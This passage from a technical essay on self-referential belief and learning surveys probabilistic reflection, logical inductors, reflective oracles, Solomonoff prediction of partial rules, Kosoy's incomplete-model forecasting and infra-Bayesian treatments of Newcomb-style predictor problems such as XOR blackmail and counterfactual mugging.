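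$$a<P(\varphi)<b\;\Rightarrow\;P\bigl(a<\mathbb{P}(\varphi)<b\bigr)=1.$$

Let $D$ be the statement that the agent's credence in $D$ is below 1/2. Whenever the agent's credence lies in an open interval, the agent is certain that it does. If its credence in $D$ were above 1/2, it would be certain of that, and so certain that $D$ is false. If its credence were below 1/2, it would be certain that $D$ is true. Both cases are contradictory, so its credence is exactly 1/2. The agent is certain that its credence lies between 0.499 and 0.501, or in any narrower open interval around 1/2, but it gives only probability 1/2 to its credence being below 1/2.

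The principle has a stranger consequence for

> $H$: The agent's credence in $H$ is below 1.

If the agent's credence in $H$ were below 1, the agent would be certain of that and therefore certain of $H$, so its credence in $H$ must be 1, which makes $H$ false. The agent is then certain of a falsehood about itself, although the error is smaller than any positive fraction. It is certain that its credence falls short of 1 by at least $1/n$ for some whole number $n$, but for each particular $n$ it is certain that the shortfall is smaller. Campbell-Moore points out that such credences badly fail the *Gaifman condition*, which requires the probability of "some number has this property" to be the limit of the probabilities of "one of the first $n$ numbers has it". Here, the probability of the general claim is 1 and the limit is 0. Her own construction can satisfy a version of the condition, which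 is an advantage of allowing ranges.

Logical inductors, the markets of Garrabrant and colleagues, gradually acquire a similar kind of self-knowledge. For each day $n$, take the sentence "the price of this sentence on day $n$ is below 50 cents". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices of these sentences converge to 50 cents. A trader could profit by buying whenever the price was below 49 cents, since the sentence would then be true and each share would eventually pay a dollar, and likewise by selling whenever the price was above 51 cents. If no trader exploits the market, the prices must therefore eventually stay between 49 and 51 cents, and the same argument works for any smaller margin.

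The price also cannot stay just above 50 cents forever. If it did, every sentence would be false, and a trader who sold a share each day would gain about 50 cents each time. So the price has to keep crossing the threshold. No trader can exploit the crossings by buying just below 50 cents and selling just above, because trades must vary continuously with the price.

### Randomising at the threshold

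Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015. A program can ask the oracle whether a machine, which may itself consult the oracle, outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than $p$ and no if it is smaller. If the two are equal, it may answer yes with any probability. The oracle draws a new random answer each time it is asked.

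Suppose a machine asks the oracle whether it will itself output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability $r$, the machine outputs 1 with probability $1-r$. If $1-r$ is more than 1/2, the oracle must always answer yes, but then the machine never outputs 1. If it is less than 1/2, the oracle must always answer no, but then the machine always outputs 1. The only consistent solution is therefore $r=1/2$. With a threshold of 1/3 instead of 1/2, the oracle must answer yes with probability 2/3.

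Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. In the definition Kusum uses, the oracle answers every question about this machine as if the probability of a 1 were some fixed number between 0.3 and 0.5. No computer can run a reflective oracle exactly, but Kusum notes that one can choose an oracle whose answer probabilities a program can approach step by step. The program cannot compute how close it is at any step.

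A machine that asks the same question a thousand times to detect whether the oracle is randomising does not create a revenge paradox. It is another machine with its own output probability, and the oracle's answers must be consistent with it too. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one oracle can meet all of these conditions at once. No machine can reliably decide whether a probability is *exactly* equal to a threshold, and this limit on self-knowledge protects the oracle much as Kripke protects his theory by keeping "has a truth-value gap" out of the language.

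### Two ways to repair a jump

A continuous function from the interval $[0,1]$ to itself always has a fixed point, but $g$ has none because it jumps from 1 to 0 at 1/2. The approaches above all repair the jump by using sets of values, but they put those sets in different places.

Campbell-Moore keeps the jump but applies $g$ to a whole set of credences at once. Adding credences to the set never removes a recommendation, so $g$ must map some set exactly to itself. Applying $g$ to the whole interval gives $\{0,1\}$, and applying $g$ to $\{0,1\}$ gives $\{0,1\}$ again. But $g$ also maps the empty set to itself, so one has to check separately that a set with this property isn't empty.

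Reflective oracles fill in the jump. At 1/2, every value from 0 to 1 becomes permissible, because the oracle can randomise with any probability:

$$\hat g(x)=\begin{cases}\{1\} & \text{if } x<\tfrac12,\\ [0,1] & \text{if } x=\tfrac12,\\ \{0\} & \text{if } x>\tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

The number 1/2 now belongs to its own set of permissible values. A theorem by Shizuo Kakutani guarantees that such a number exists whenever every set of permissible values is non-empty and convex and the permissible pairs $(x,y)$ include all their limits. The existence proof for reflective oracles uses an infinite-dimensional version of this theorem. It treats an oracle as a list of probabilities, one for each question, and shows that some list is permissible given itself.

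Christiano and colleagues used the same kind of theorem. For each assignment of credences, they considered all the assignments that would satisfy the reflection principle if the original were the true one. The principle is about open intervals because a principle that required exact knowledge would break the theorem's condition on limits. Credences of 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on all justify certainty that the credence is below 1/2, but their limit, 1/2, does not.

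Both kinds of proof therefore use a set of permissible values. In Campbell-Moore's approach, this set becomes the agent's state of belief, while in the others it appears only at the threshold and the agent ends up with a single number. Filling in the jump in $g$ also removes her reason for rejecting convex sets. The resulting $\hat g$ maps the credence 1/2 to every value from 0 to 1, so the whole interval is stable.

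| Approach | Credence in $D$ | Credence in the free throw | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kripkean ranges | 0 to 1 | 0.1 to 1 | A single credence, and certainty in "$D$ or not $D$" |
| Stable sets | $\{0,1\}$ | $\{0.1,1\}$ | A single credence |
| Probabilistic reflection | 1/2 | 1/2 | Exact self-knowledge |
| Logical inductor | approaches 1/2 | approaches 1/2 | Exact self-knowledge, and coherence on any given day |
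| Reflective oracle | 1/2 | 1/2 | Determinism |

The precise approaches give the free throw a probability of 1/2, but whether this is accurate depends on how the world reacts to the agent. If the outcome depends on the player's exact credence, the throw succeeds only one time in ten, because 1/2 is not below 1/2. If the outcome depends instead on a reflective oracle's answer to whether success has a probability above 1/2, the oracle answers yes five times in nine. The throw then succeeds with probability $0.1+0.9\times\tfrac49=\tfrac12$, and the credence is right. For a player with the set of credences $\{0.1,1\}$, the example doesn't determine what happens, because one is below 1/2 and the other is not.

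## Can an agent learn a regularity without modelling everything else?

Reflective oracles give an agent consistent beliefs about itself, and Kusum has also used them on a simpler problem, learning the copying rule when the other bits are free. The earlier Bayesian with two hypotheses did badly on a hundred matching pairs because it scored the copying hypothesis on the free bits too. A richer prior or hypotheses that make no claim about the free bits might avoid this. Either approach succeeds if the agent comes to expect the repetition wherever the free bits come from.

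### A prior over every program

Solomonoff induction is the best-known attempt at a prior that leaves nothing out. It gives each program of length $\ell$ a weight of $2^{-\ell}$. The probability $M(x)$ that a sequence starts with $x$ is the total weight of the programs whose output starts with $x$. The usual convergence guarantee holds only if a computable probability measure generates the sequence, and free bits need not come from one. Hutter asked whether the predictor learns the copying rule anyway, and Lattimore and colleagues report that experts failed to answer the question for six years.

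They found that it can fail, because some programs stop producing output. Suppose we choose a number $n$, say 20, and build a string bit by bit. Whenever we find that $M$ gives one of the two continuations more than $2^{-20}$, about a millionth, we append the other bit. Each step discards more than $2^{-20}$ of the total weight, so the process ends after at most about a million steps, when neither continuation has more than $2^{-20}$. But the string itself has much more weight, because a short program that contains $n$ can carry out the construction, print the string and then hang. As $n$ grows, the weight of that program shrinks roughly like $1/n^2$, while the weight of the continuations shrinks like $2^{-n}$. For large $n$, nearly all the string's weight therefore belongs to programs that print nothing further.

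Lattimore and colleagues join such strings for larger and larger $n$ and write every bit twice, so that every second bit copies the one before it. At infinitely many of these copied bits, the predictor's probability for the correct bit is still below some fixed number less than 1.

Rescaling the two bits' probabilities to sum to 1 removes the problem, because the missing probability does not go to the wrong bit. If $M$ gives 0.3 to the right bit and 0.001 to the wrong one, Solomonoff's normalised version gives the right bit $0.3/0.301\approx0.997$. Lattimore and colleagues prove that the normalised probability of the right bit converges to 1 on the copied bits, however the free bits arise. Their theorem covers any program that always halts and, after each history, either names the next bit or abstains. If such a program makes infinitely many predictions on a sequence and all of them are correct,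 the normalised probability of the bit it names converges to 1.

The proof concerns the programs whose output breaks the rule. Each of these programs has a first point where its output breaks the rule, so it specifies a finite string that ends there. A theorem of Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky shows that, along any infinite sequence, the programs that specify a finite string and where it ends have a share of the weight that tends to zero as the string gets longer.

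The wrong bit's probability also goes to zero in the ordinary version, so that version still eventually ranks the right bit first. Wyeth and Hutter interpret missing probability as ignorance, which gives this version a probability interval for the right bit. The upper end approaches 1, while the lower end keeps dropping.

A single distribution over complete sequences can therefore learn every deterministic rule of this kind, which weakens the case for partial hypotheses. But the theorem does not establish how long the learning takes. Lattimore and colleagues also left open the case of rules that give only probabilities, such as "every second bit repeats the one before it with probability 0.8".

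### A market for partial rules

Kosoy's 2017 theorem covers such rules by making each one a hypothesis in its own right. A forecaster $F$ assigns a probability measure over whole sequences to every history. Take any countable list of incomplete models, and for each model $M$ let $M_n$ be a closed convex set that contains everything its members predict after the first $n$ bits. Kosoy proves that there is one forecaster such that, for every $M$ on the list and every true measure in $M$,

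$$\lim_{n\to\infty} d_n\bigl(F(x_{1:n}),\,M_n(x_{1:n})\bigr)=0$$

with probability one. The distance $d_n$ compares expected values of payoffs that are bounded and don't change too abruptly, and in the copying example it gives the near future more weight. The true measure can be any member of the model. It can even depend on the forecasts, so an opponent who reads them before choosing each free bit cannot stop the forecaster from learning the copying rule.

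The proof sets up a market much like the one in logical induction. Gamblers bet against the forecaster, whose expectations set the prices. Suppose the forecaster gives probability $p$ that the next pair matches. A gambler betting on the copying rule could buy $1-p$ tickets, each costing $p$ dollars and paying a dollar on a match. If the pair matches, the gambler gains $(1-p)^2$ dollars.

A second gambler bets on the opposite rule, that the bits of a pair always differ, and buys $p$ tickets on a mismatch. At $p=1/2$, each gambler buys half a ticket for 25 cents. Whatever happens, one gains 25 cents and the other loses the same amount, so together they make no profit. If the bets vary continuously with the forecast, then by a fixed-point theorem there is some forecast at which the gamblers as a group make no profit, even if infinitely many of them are betting on whole sequences.

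Each gambler has a limited budget, and Kosoy scales the bets so that all possible losses add up to a finite amount. So if the group never makes a profit, no single gambler can win without limit. Suppose the copying gambler can win at most \$5. Whenever $p$ is 0.9 or less, a match earns this gambler at least a cent, so if every pair matches, $p$ can be 0.9 or less at most 500 times. The same argument works for any threshold below 1, so $p$ converges to 1.

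For other incomplete models, the gambler looks for a ticket whose price is below its expected value under every measure in the model. In one of Kosoy's examples, each observation is 0, 1 or 2, and sensor noise gives each symbol a probability of at least 0.1. If the forecast gives 2 a probability of 0.04, a ticket that pays a dollar if 2 appears costs 4 cents but has an expected value of at least 10 cents, so the gambler can buy it without knowing which measure is true.

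Because the model is convex, there is always an underpriced ticket when the forecast lies outside it. If a model contained only two probabilities of rain, 0.1 and 0.9, a forecast of 0.5 would lie outside it, but neither a ticket on rain nor one on dry weather would be underpriced according to both probabilities.

A bet with a positive expected profit may still lose, so Kosoy has the gamblers bet only when the expected profit is at least a fixed fraction of the amount at risk. With probability one, such a gambler never loses an infinite amount, and wins an infinite amount if the stakes add up to infinity. The market rules out infinite winnings, so the total stakes must be finite and the mispricing has to disappear. Bets on the distant future take a long time to settle, so each gambler also waits until earlier bets are nearly decided before making new ones.

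An environment can satisfy several incomplete models at once. For example, every second bit might repeat the one before it, while each of the other bits is 1 with probability at least 0.6. Kosoy's forecaster converges to both rules, because for each rule there is a gambler who profits until the forecasts satisfy it. But two different complete hypotheses cannot both be the true measure, and a Bayesian has to divide a total weight of 1 between them.

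Kosoy's theorem guarantees weaker convergence than a Bayesian gets from a true complete hypothesis. For any fixed $k$, the forecaster becomes nearly certain that the pair $k$ places ahead will match. But a forecaster can satisfy the theorem while always giving probability zero to "all future pairs will match". For example, after $n$ pairs, it could give each later pair an independent $1/n$ chance of a mismatch. The theorem proves only that a suitable forecaster exists, so it gives no learning rate or practical algorithm.

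### Experts that sleep

If the agent only needs to predict the next bit, learning the copying rule is a special case of prediction with experts that may abstain, which Freund, Schapire and colleagues studied in *Using and combining predictors that specialize* (1997). In their example of sorting news articles into categories such as politics and sport, each expert responds to a particular word and is "asleep" when the word does not appear. The algorithm averages the predictions of the awake experts and updates their weights by Bayes's rule, keeping their total weight the same. It does not change the sleeping experts' weights.

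Koolen, Adamskiy and Warmuth, in *Putting Bayes to sleep*, give this a Bayesian interpretation. They assign each sleeping expert the forecast of the whole mixture, an idea they credit to *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009). This definition is circular, since the mixture's forecast is an average that includes the sleeping experts' forecasts, but it has a unique solution, which is the average over the experts that are awake. Every expert then has a prediction for every bit, so ordinary Bayesian updating applies.

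This reverses the result for the hundred matching pairs (ninety 11s and ten 00s), which had favoured the rival that gives every bit a probability of 0.9 of being a 1. Let the copying expert sleep on the free bits, and let both start with a weight of 1/2. On a free bit, the mixture's forecast $q$ has to satisfy

$$q=\tfrac12\cdot0.9+\tfrac12\,q,$$

so $q=0.9$. The two experts then give the same forecast, and the free bit doesn't change their weights. On the copied bits, the copying expert gives every outcome probability 1, while the rival gives 0.9 to each repeated 1 and 0.1 to each repeated 0. Over the hundred pairs, this favours copying by about 130 trillion to 1.

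There is also a guarantee for any sequence. If an expert starts with weight $w$, gives each observed bit $x_t$ a probability $p(x_t)$ when it is awake, and the mixture gives that bit $q(x_t)$, then

$$\sum_{t\ \text{awake}}\ln\frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\le\ln\frac1w.$$

For the copying expert, $p(x_t)$ is always 1. With $w=1/2$, the product of the mixture's probabilities for the copied bits therefore stays at or above 1/2, however long the sequence runs.

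So a Bayesian can leave the free bits out of the copying hypothesis and still have a probability for each of them. But a sleeping expert can only choose when to predict. When awake, it has to give exact probabilities, so it can't represent the noisy sensor, where each symbol has a probability of at least 0.1.

### Clipping the predictor's own forecast

Kusum extends the idea to rules that give an interval. Let $l(x)$ and $u(x)$ be computable lower and upper bounds on the probability that the next bit after $x$ is a 1. The copying rule sets both bounds equal to the previous bit when that bit is due to be repeated, and uses 0 and 1 everywhere else. Let $d_t$ be the distance at step $t$ from the predictor's forecast to the interval, which is zero if the forecast lies inside. Kusum's predictor $\xi$ is a Solomonoff-style mixture over programs that can consult a reflective oracle. For every probability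 measure $\mu$ that obeys the bounds, computable or not,

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}d_t^2\Bigr]\le\frac{(K(l,u)+C)\ln2}{2}.$$

Here $K(l,u)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes both bounds, and $C$ is the same constant for every rule. If $K(l,u)+C$ were 100, the expected total squared error would be at most about 35. Over an infinite sequence, the forecast would then miss the interval by more than 0.1 at most about 3,500 times on average, and by more than 0.5 at most about 140 times.

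The proof compares $\xi$ with a corrected version of itself, the hypothesis $\nu$. Suppose the rule requires the probability of a 1 to be at least 0.6, and $\xi$ gives 0.4. Then $\nu$ moves the forecast to the nearest permitted value, 0.6. If the forecast is already inside the permitted interval, $\nu$ does not change it.

This corrected hypothesis is already on the predictor's list, because a program with access to the oracle can compute $\xi$'s forecasts to any accuracy and then clip them. Describing that program takes only a fixed number of bits beyond $K(l,u)$. The ordinary Solomonoff predictor lacks this property because its conditional probabilities are harder to compute than those of the hypotheses it mixes.

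Dominance, the guarantee that a Bayesian mixture never does much worse than a hypothesis on its list, therefore limits the corrected version's advantage on every sequence and at every time:

$$\ln\frac{\nu(x_{1:n})}{\xi(x_{1:n})}\le(K(l,u)+C)\ln2.$$

But $\nu$ gains an advantage on average whenever $\xi$ leaves the interval. If the true probability of a 1 is 0.6, moving the forecast from 0.4 to 0.6 improves the expected logarithmic score by about 0.081. If the true probability is higher, the improvement is larger. In general, the expected improvement is at least $2d_t^2$, which here is 0.08. Since the total advantage is bounded, the expected sum of the $2d_t^2$ terms is bounded too.

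The corrected hypothesis plays the same role as Kosoy's gambler, with a logarithmic score instead of money. Several rules can again hold at once. Once $\xi$'s forecasts satisfy all of them, clipping leaves the forecasts unchanged, so none of the corrected hypotheses has a further advantage.

Kusum's theorem settles the question about probabilistic rules for the reflective predictor, but the question remains open for the ordinary predictor. If every second bit repeats the one before it with probability 0.8, the probability that the reflective predictor gives to a repeat converges to 0.8 with probability one. Lattimore and colleagues had also suggested that the total error on a deterministic rule might be at most proportional to the length of its program. For the reflective predictor, dominance yields such a bound. On the copied bits, $\nu$ always gives the right bit probability 1, so the amounts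 by which $\xi$'s probabilities for the right bits fall short of 1 sum to at most $(K(l,u)+C)\ln2$.

Kusum proves a similar result for events that depend on the next $m$ bits, such as "at least three of the next ten bits are 1". The bound grows slightly faster than $m$, so it does not cover arbitrarily distant forecasts all at once. Kosoy's theorem also allows a wider range of incomplete models than computable intervals.

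Even the forecasts for the free bits are guaranteed to be *calibrated*. On every sequence, if $\xi$ keeps giving forecasts close to 0.7, the proportion of 1s at those steps eventually stays close to 0.7. In an environment that always outputs the bit to which $\xi$ assigns lower probability, forecasts near 0.7 would always be followed by a 0, so $\xi$ can make only finitely many of them. The same holds for any other value away from 1/2, so the forecasts converge to 1/2.

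All this depends on an oracle that no computer can run exactly. For a finite list of rules, though, clipping doesn't need one. At each step, let $w_i$ be the current weight of rule $i$, and look for a forecast $q$ that equals the weighted average of its own clipped versions:

$$q=\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{clip}_i(q).$$

The right-hand side varies continuously with $q$ and stays between 0 and 1, so a solution exists, and a computer can approximate it. For example, suppose half the weight is on the copying rule and half is on a rule that the probability of a 1 never exceeds 0.9. After a free bit that was a 1, the forecast must satisfy $q=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\min(q,0.9)$, so $q=0.95$. Kusum's argument then applies with $\ln(1/w_i)$ in place of $(K(l,u)+C)\ln2$, where $w_i$ is the starting weight.

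*Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice* (2007) already considered experts whose advice depends continuously on the learner's own prediction, and a clipped forecast is advice of that kind. The oracle adds a single predictor for all computable rules. No program can list exactly those rules, because it cannot exclude every candidate that runs forever on some history.

None of these results specifies how an agent should act. The reflective predictor has an exact probability for every free bit, so an agent that maximises expected utility will bet on those bits. Calibration offers some protection over many small bets at similar odds, but not for one large bet. Kusum's theorems are also about a sequence that the agent only watches, and they don't compare the consequences of different actions.

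### Learning what is possible

An agent could also be asked for the set of outcomes that the rule allows, with no probabilities at all. Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, gives the example of a car. A learner might know nothing about what the driver will do, but it can still learn that a car at rest can only accelerate so fast. A hypothesis $h$ assigns to each situation $x$ a set $h(x)$ of possible outcomes. The learner also answers with a set $\alpha$, and then sees the actual outcome $y$. If $h^*$ is the true hypothesis, the answer is correct when

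$$y\in\alpha\subseteq h^*(x).$$

The learner makes an overconfidence mistake if $\alpha$ leaves out the actual outcome, and an underconfidence mistake if $\alpha$ includes an outcome that the true hypothesis rules out. In the copying sequence, "0 or 1" is correct for a free bit but underconfident for a copied bit.

The problem is harder because the learner never finds out directly about its underconfidence mistakes. Suppose there are infinitely many numbered boxes, and in each round someone opens a box and shows the learner a 0 or a 1. One box can only ever contain a 1, while the others can contain either. If a box has shown ten 1s in a row, answering "0 or 1" is a mistake if this is the special box, but answering "1" is a mistake if a 0 comes next.

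Over 10,000 rounds, the learner could answer "0 or 1" for each box until that box has shown a hundred 1s and no 0, then switch to "1". It makes at most 100 underconfidence mistakes, all on the special box. Each overconfidence mistake requires a different box that has already shown a hundred 1s, so it makes at most 99 of those. Switching sooner would risk more overconfidence mistakes, and switching later would risk more underconfidence mistakes. Kosoy's lower bound implies that no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than 100 mistakes in total.

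Kosoy proves that when the number of outcomes is finite, the best guarantee over $N$ rounds is a constant number of mistakes, roughly $\sqrt N$ mistakes, or $N$, depending on the class of hypotheses. In the classical problem, where each hypothesis allows exactly one outcome in each situation, the $\sqrt N$ case doesn't occur. Finite classes can also be much harder to learn in the new setting. With a thousand hypotheses, a learner may have to make 999 mistakes, compared with at most about 10 in the classical problem.

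The middle case also occurs in apple tasting, a problem where a learner finds out whether an apple is good only by eating it. Kosoy shows that each apple-tasting problem has a matching problem in the new setting with the same best guarantee. All these results assume that the true hypothesis is on the learner's list. Kosoy reports that early attempts to drop this assumption suggest the classical methods don't work.

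Other researchers ask the learner to predict a single acceptable outcome instead of a set. The learner can then answer either 0 or 1 on a free bit and only has to be right on the copied bits. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) compares learners that are told whether their answer was acceptable with learners that aren't. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026) bounds the number of mistakes in a version without that feedback and uses the method to predict sequences.

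A forecaster that gives probabilities can predict the boxes well without deciding which outcomes are possible. Suppose there are a hundred boxes, and the forecaster puts half its weight on a fair coin and divides the rest equally among a hundred experts, each of which predicts a 1 for its own box and makes no forecast for the others. The expert for the special box starts with a weight of 1/200, so the mixture's total logarithmic loss on that box is at most $\ln200\approx5.3$, however many rounds there are. Logarithmic scoring penalizes vagueness, because a forecast of 1/2 scores worse than a forecast of 1 every time a 1 appears. After a long run of 1s, the forecaster can give 99 percent to another 1 without settling whether a 0 could ever appear. A maximin agent whose hypotheses are sets of possible outcomes does need to settle this, since a 0 counts towards its worst case only if the box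 can contain one.

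## What happens when someone predicts the agent?

Gelb describes a betting game in which a good predictor can take money from a Bayesian round after round. There are two yes-no questions, A and B, and the four pairs of answers are equally likely. The predictor, Omega, asks one of the questions. Bob, the Bayesian, can bet on yes, bet on no, or refuse to bet. He gains \$1.10 if he is right and loses \$1 if he is wrong. Omega knows the answers and how Bob would bet on each question.

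A bet that wins half the time gains 5 cents on average, so Bob bets. But he would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time. In all other cases, Omega can ask a question that he will get wrong, so his average result is

$$\tfrac14\cdot1.10-\tfrac34\cdot1=-0.475.$$

He loses 47.5 cents a round, and he could have refused and lost nothing.

This works only if Bob believes that Omega's choice of question does not depend on how he would bet. He can still think that Omega prefers to ask A when the answer is no, or that questions and answers are correlated in any other way. Whichever question he hears, he gives at least one of the two answers a probability of 1/2 or more, so he expects to gain at least 5 cents by betting on it. To refuse, he needs a hypothesis under which the question depends on how he would bet. Gelb considers this an odd causal structure for Bob to believe in, but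 it is true in this game. A Bayesian who includes it calculates the loss of 47.5 cents and refuses.

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, needs no hypothesis about Omega's method to refuse the bet, because her credal set contains every way in which the choice of question could depend on the answers. If she plans to bet on yes both times, the set includes a distribution in which Omega asks a question whose answer is no whenever there is one, and her expected result is again −47.5 cents. Betting on only one of the questions is slightly worse, because Omega could ask that question exactly when she would be wrong, for an expected loss of 50 cents. If she had a coin whose result Omega could not foresee, she should bet and let the coin choose her answer, because she would win half the time however Omega picked the question.

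None of the distributions in Ingrid's set refers to her bets, but her policy matters because she works out the worst case separately for each policy. Kosoy told Filan that facing a predictor is a special case of non-realizability, since an agent cannot fully predict someone who predicts it. Ingrid doesn't need to predict Omega, because she leaves its choice open and assumes the worst. But some predictors reward an agent for having the right policy, and an agent that assumes the worst about them would lose that reward.

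### Making wrong predictions vanish

The best-known problem of this kind is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. The agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box that holds \$1,000. Before the agent chooses, a predictor called Omega puts \$1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

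Under *causal decision theory*, an agent should consider only what its act would cause. The act can't change what is in the boxes, so the agent should take both and be \$1,000 better off either way. Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent should choose the act that would be the best news. Taking only the opaque box is strong evidence that it contains \$1 million, so the agent should take only that box.

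An ordinary credal set doesn't help here. If the agent leaves open whether the opaque box is full, the worst case is an empty box whatever the agent does, so the agent takes both boxes. Kosoy and Appel therefore add a rule about wrong predictions. Gelb presents the model as a *supra-POMDP*. The name comes from the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of an agent that sees only part of its environment's state. The state here consists of a predicted policy and the observations so far. The agent can't see the predicted policy and has no probabilities for it.

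If the agent acts as the predicted policy would, the game continues by its normal rules. If it does anything else, that course of events loses all its probability. The remaining probabilities can then add up to less than one, and the missing part represents a contradiction. Each new round begins with a new prediction, about which the agent is again completely ignorant.

The model measures outcomes as losses between 0 and 1. The score of a policy $\pi$ in one round is its largest expected loss over all the predictions $\pi'$ that Omega might have made:

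$$\text{score}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\sum_h \theta_{\pi,\pi'}(h)\,L(h).$$

Here $h$ ranges over the possible courses of the round, $L(h)$ is the loss, and $\theta_{\pi,\pi'}(h)$ is the probability that remains on $h$. Probability that has been removed adds nothing to the sum, so it has the same effect as a loss of zero. If the agent would certainly prove a prediction wrong, the whole sum is zero, so that prediction can't be what makes a policy's worst case bad. If a share $\lambda$ of the probability remains, the prediction is treated like a distribution that belongs to a fuzzy hypothesis to degree $\lambda$.

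In Newcomb's problem, let the loss be 0 for a million dollars and 1 for \$1,000:

| Policy | Omega predicts "opaque box only" | Omega predicts "both boxes" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | 0 | 0 (vanished) | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 0 (vanished) | 1 | 1 |

The agent takes only the opaque box. Taking both boxes and finding a million in one of them would pay more, but that outcome contradicts the prediction, so it has zero probability.

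In *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, part of the series in which Kosoy and Appel introduced their theory, an agent that contradicts a prediction instead reaches a state called Nirvana, where it receives infinite reward. The worst case then never includes a wrong prediction that the agent has any chance of exposing. The series also mentions a version in which Nirvana gives the highest ordinary reward forever. This version is mathematically cleaner, but its reward may be too small to exclude a wrong prediction about a situation that is very unlikely or far in the future.

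The trick also works without pessimism. An agent that assumed the best case and treated a contradicted prediction as infinitely bad would also take only the opaque box, because it too would compare only the cases in which Omega is right.

### Blackmail and a coin toss

In *XOR blackmail*, there is a 1 percent chance that an agent's house has termites, which would cost the agent a million dollars. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict what the agent will do. The blackmailer's letter claims that either there are no termites and the agent will pay \$1,000, or there are termites and the agent will not pay. The blackmailer sends the letter only if this claim is true.

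An agent that would pay gets the letter whenever its house is free of termites, so it usually loses \$1,000, and it still loses \$1 million if there are termites. An agent that would refuse gets the letter only when its house has termites. In millions of dollars, the average loss is $0.99\times0.001+0.01=0.01099$ for the agent that would pay and 0.01 for the agent that would refuse. The agent's policy determines when the letter comes but has no effect on the termites.

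*Counterfactual mugging* starts with a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for \$100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent \$10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that pays gains \$4,950 on average, while an agent that refuses gets nothing. If losses are scaled so that receiving \$10,000 is 0 and paying \$100 is 1, getting nothing is about 0.99.

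To score these policies, we also need to consider wrong predictions.

| Problem | Policy | Loss if Omega or the blackmailer predicts correctly | Loss if the prediction is wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR blackmail | Pay | 0.01099 | 0 | 0.01099 |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Counterfactual mugging | Pay | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |

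If Omega wrongly predicts that the paying agent would refuse, the agent pays after heads and contradicts the prediction, so that half of the probability vanishes. After tails, the agent gets nothing and cannot contradict the prediction, so a loss of 0.99 remains with probability 1/2. The total loss is 0.495, just below the expected loss of 0.5 when Omega is right. In all four rows, the wrong prediction never gives a larger loss than the correct one, so the score equals the policy's true average loss. The infra-Bayesian agent refuses the blackmailer and pays Omega.

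### When nothing exposes a wrong prediction

The construction can fail if a wrong prediction keeps the agent out of the only situation where it could prove the prediction wrong. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. Omega puts a million in the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent would leave the \$1,000 behind on seeing the million. A policy now has to specify what to do when the second box is full and when it is empty.

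The best policy is to take only the second box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. Omega predicts this and fills the box, so the agent gets a million dollars. If we count that as a loss of 0 and getting nothing as a loss of 1, then getting \$1,000 is a loss of 0.999.

The construction nevertheless gives this policy a score of 0.999. In the worst case, Omega wrongly predicts that the agent would always take both boxes, so it leaves the second one empty. The agent sees the empty box and takes both, as Omega predicted, so no probability vanishes. The agent would have left the \$1,000 behind if the second box had been full, but that situation never arises. The policy of always taking both boxes also scores 0.999, so the agent has no reason to choose the policy that would have earned it a million dollars.

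The result is different if Omega predicts what the agent would do on seeing the second box empty, and leaves it empty if and only if it predicts that the agent would take both boxes. The best policy is to leave the \$1,000 behind if the second box is empty and to take both if it is full, which earns \$1,001,000. If Omega wrongly predicts that the agent would take both on seeing an empty box, the agent finds the box empty and leaves the \$1,000, which contradicts the prediction. The construction therefore recommends the best policy.

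*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* explains that a perfect predictor causes trouble when the agent has to give something up in a good situation so that the situation can arise, because a wrong prediction can then prevent it from ever arising. The predictor causes no trouble when the agent has to make a bad situation worse to stop it from arising.

A condition called *pseudocausality* rules out the second kind of problem. Suppose $\pi^*$ is a best policy. Let $\text{supp}(\nu^\pi)$ be the set of histories that can actually happen to an agent with policy $\pi$ in the problem $\nu$, and let $C_{\pi^*}$ be the set of histories in which every action is one that $\pi^*$ would have taken. A problem is pseudocausal if it has a best policy $\pi^*$ such that, for every policy $\pi$,

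$$\text{supp}(\nu^\pi)\subseteq C_{\pi^*}\;\Rightarrow\;\pi\text{ is also a best policy}.$$

So a policy can't be worse than $\pi^*$ merely because of what it would do in situations that never arise under it. The transparent problem violates this condition. An agent that always takes both boxes only sees an empty second box. The best policy would also take both boxes in that situation, yet the agent ends up \$999,000 poorer than one that follows the best policy. Newcomb's original problem, XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging are all pseudocausal.

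Gelb presents a theorem about agents that face the same pseudocausal problem repeatedly and care almost as much about later rounds as earlier ones. In the limit where they care about all rounds equally, the best score in the construction equals the smallest loss any policy can achieve against the real predictor. Policies that get close to the best score also get close to this loss.

In the proof, the agent follows $\pi^*$ in every round. A wrong prediction can raise its loss in a round above the optimum only if some of the probability also vanishes. At most a fixed share $\alpha<1$ of the probability survives each such round, so at most $\alpha^m$ survives $m of them. After many such rounds, the remaining probability is too small to add much to the expected loss, while a few such rounds barely change the average loss over a long series.

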